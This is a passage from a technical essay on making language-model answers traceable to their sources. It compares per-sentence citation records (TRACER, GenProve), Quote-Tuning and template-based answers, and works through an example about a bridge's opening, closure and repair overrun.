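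Some later systems isolate the inputs to a whole answer instead of to each sentence. *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes one for medical records. A language model sorts the sentences of a patient's notes into essential, supplementary and irrelevant. The system then writes an answer of at most 75 words from the question and the selected sentences. The rest of the notes can't affect the answer directly, but the model still generates the citations within it. Kadusabe's system, which passes selected sentences to the small model Mistral 7B, scored 31.6% in the same task, barely above the baseline. Verbatim sentences scored much higher, at 42.01%, but the systems also selected sentences differently, so copying may not explain the gap.

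### Free sentences with a record attached

The loosest designs let the model write freely but require a record for every sentence. In TRACER, the record identifies the tool call that supplied the evidence, quotes the evidence, and classifies the sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference. Applied to the bridge documents, a record might look like this:

```
sentence:     "The bridge closed in March 2021 because of corrosion."
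source:       document 2
source_text:  "closed in March 2021"
relation:     compression
```

The instructions for building TRACER's training data require the source text to be an exact substring of the tool's output. One line of code could enforce that rule, and this record would pass even though the cause has no source. Code could also reject a false "quotation" by comparing the strings. Deciding whether a sentence is a fair compression or a valid inference requires judging what it means.

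Yu and colleagues used such a judge in training, with the reward

R = correct × traceable × (1 + 0.5 × share of tool calls cited).

The first two factors are each either 1 or 0, and a single faulty record makes "traceable" 0. A correct answer with sound records that cites three of its four tool calls scores 1.375, but the same answer with one bad record scores 0. This training raised the share of answers whose records all passed from 77.5% to 93.6%, and the share of correct answers from 73.6% to 78.2%. But the rule applies only during training, so the finished system does not block answers with bad records. Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than a string comparison, determined which records passed.

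The records are also weak evidence of where each sentence came from. To build the training data, a model that already had the correct answer wrote a full response, split it into sentences and then found source text for each one, so TRACER learned from citations added after the text was written. A filter did test whether the output depended on the cited evidence, by discarding records if removing that evidence left the answer and its record unchanged. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record does not prove that the model used the evidence.

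In one of their examples, the model was asked when a motorcycle manufacturer first entered racing. It called an image describer, a text reader and a search engine, but its records cited only the image describer and the search engine. The researchers call the text reader's output redundant. Taint tracking would still have included that output in the answer's label, because it was in the prompt when the model wrote the answer.

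*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write similar records for answers drawn from documents. Each record gives a document, a sentence number and one of the same three relations. The format was valid in 99.85% of outputs, but the F1 score against the reference records was only 51.2. GPT-5, prompted but not trained for the task, achieved the same format validity with an F1 of 17.9, so valid formatting is very weak evidence that a record is correct.

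The F1 score is strict, because citing a different sentence that states the same fact counts as an error. Comparing only the documents cited raised F1 to 92.4, so the model usually finds the right document but often gets the sentence or the relation wrong. A model judge scored its records 4.43 out of 5 for quotation, 2.45 for compression and 1.40 for inference, and human raters gave a similar ranking. The records are therefore least reliable for inferences like the 28% overrun, where the reader most needs help. Rewarding only the records during training raised their F1 to 60.3, but the answers became much less like the reference answers.

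In TRACER's data, 66.5% of the records are quotations, which suggests that code could check a large share of the evidence by comparing strings. For this kind of short answer about an image, that figure is an upper limit on how many free sentences could move to a stricter layer, because a quotation record can include the model's own words. If a text reader returns "Yamaha" and the model writes that the visible text reads "Yamaha", only the name is an exact copy. In GenProve, "quotation" even includes close paraphrase.

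### Training a model to quote

Training can also make a model quote more without any record or slot. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Quote-Tuning. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that also occur in Wikipedia. Quote-Tuning then trains the model to prefer a high-scoring answer to a lower-scoring one of similar length.

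For a Llama 2 chat model, the average share rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on factual questions. When the base model continued Wikipedia passages, the share rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. By automatic measures, the answers to the factual questions became slightly more accurate and more fluent. When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James, while the tuned model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, partly in Wikipedia's words.

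A model trained with Quote-Tuning isn't forced to quote, and when it does, it quotes from its weights, not from retrieved pages. The scoring program checks whether a sequence occurs in Wikipedia but not where, so a match doesn't supply a citation. As with OLMoTrace, the match may also come from a page about another bridge, since "The bridge opened in 1962" is just long enough to count. Quote-Tuning guarantees nothing by itself, but it could make other designs work better by increasing the amount of text that code can match.

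### The bridge answer rebuilt

A designer can combine these methods by putting each claim in the strictest layer that can express it. For the bridge, the model would write a plan instead of an answer:

```
state(opened, doc1)
state(closed, doc2)
state(overrun, doc2, doc3)
state(no_other_closure, doc1, doc2, doc3)
unsourced("Corrosion may have caused the closure.")
```

Code would turn the plan into text:

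> The bridge opened in 1962. [1]
>
> The bridge closed in March 2021. [2]
>
> Repairs ran about 28% over budget. [2, 3]
>
> None of the three documents searched mentions another closure. Other records may list more. [1, 2, 3]
>
> *Unsourced:* Corrosion may have caused the closure.

The two dates are slots inside approved sentences, and code computes the overrun.

For the claim of absence, an extractor reads all three documents and lists every closure it finds. Code prints the sentence only if the list contains only the March 2021 closure. Unlike the original claim, this sentence would stay true if a council archive described another closure. It would be false only if one of the three documents mentioned a closure that the extractor missed.

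The cause doesn't fit any template, so the designer has to remove it or mark it. Removal is safer where a guess could do harm, as with a drug dose. Marking keeps a suggestion that an engineer might want to follow up. The mark should be "unsourced", not "from memory", because the model had read the documents and code can't determine whether the idea came from them or from memory. As with citation slots, the model must not be able to imitate the mark or remove it.

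If no template covers a request, such as one for a summary of an inspection report, the system could write the answer from isolated spans, attach a record and run a checker. The interface would then mark that text as checked, so readers would not mistake it for the sentences that code controls.

In this small example, the opening year, the closing date and the overrun stay almost unchanged, the claim of absence becomes narrower, and the cause no longer counts as a sourced claim. An answer that relied more on explanation would lose more.

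| Sentence | Guaranteed by structure | Only checked | Marked as uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1962. | The wording is the approved one, and the year is an exact copy from Document 1 | The copied text gives the opening year | Nothing |
| The bridge closed in March 2021. | The wording is the approved one, and the date is an exact copy from Document 2 | The copied text gives the closing date | Nothing |
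| Repairs ran about 28% over budget. | The figures are exact copies from Documents 2 and 3, and the formula and rounding are the approved ones | The copied figures are the budget and the final cost of the same repairs | Nothing |
| None of the three documents searched mentions another closure. | The extractor received the full text of all three documents, and its list contained one closure | The extractor missed no closure | Closures that appear only in other records |
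| Corrosion may have caused the closure. | The "unsourced" mark appears beside the sentence | Nothing | The whole claim |
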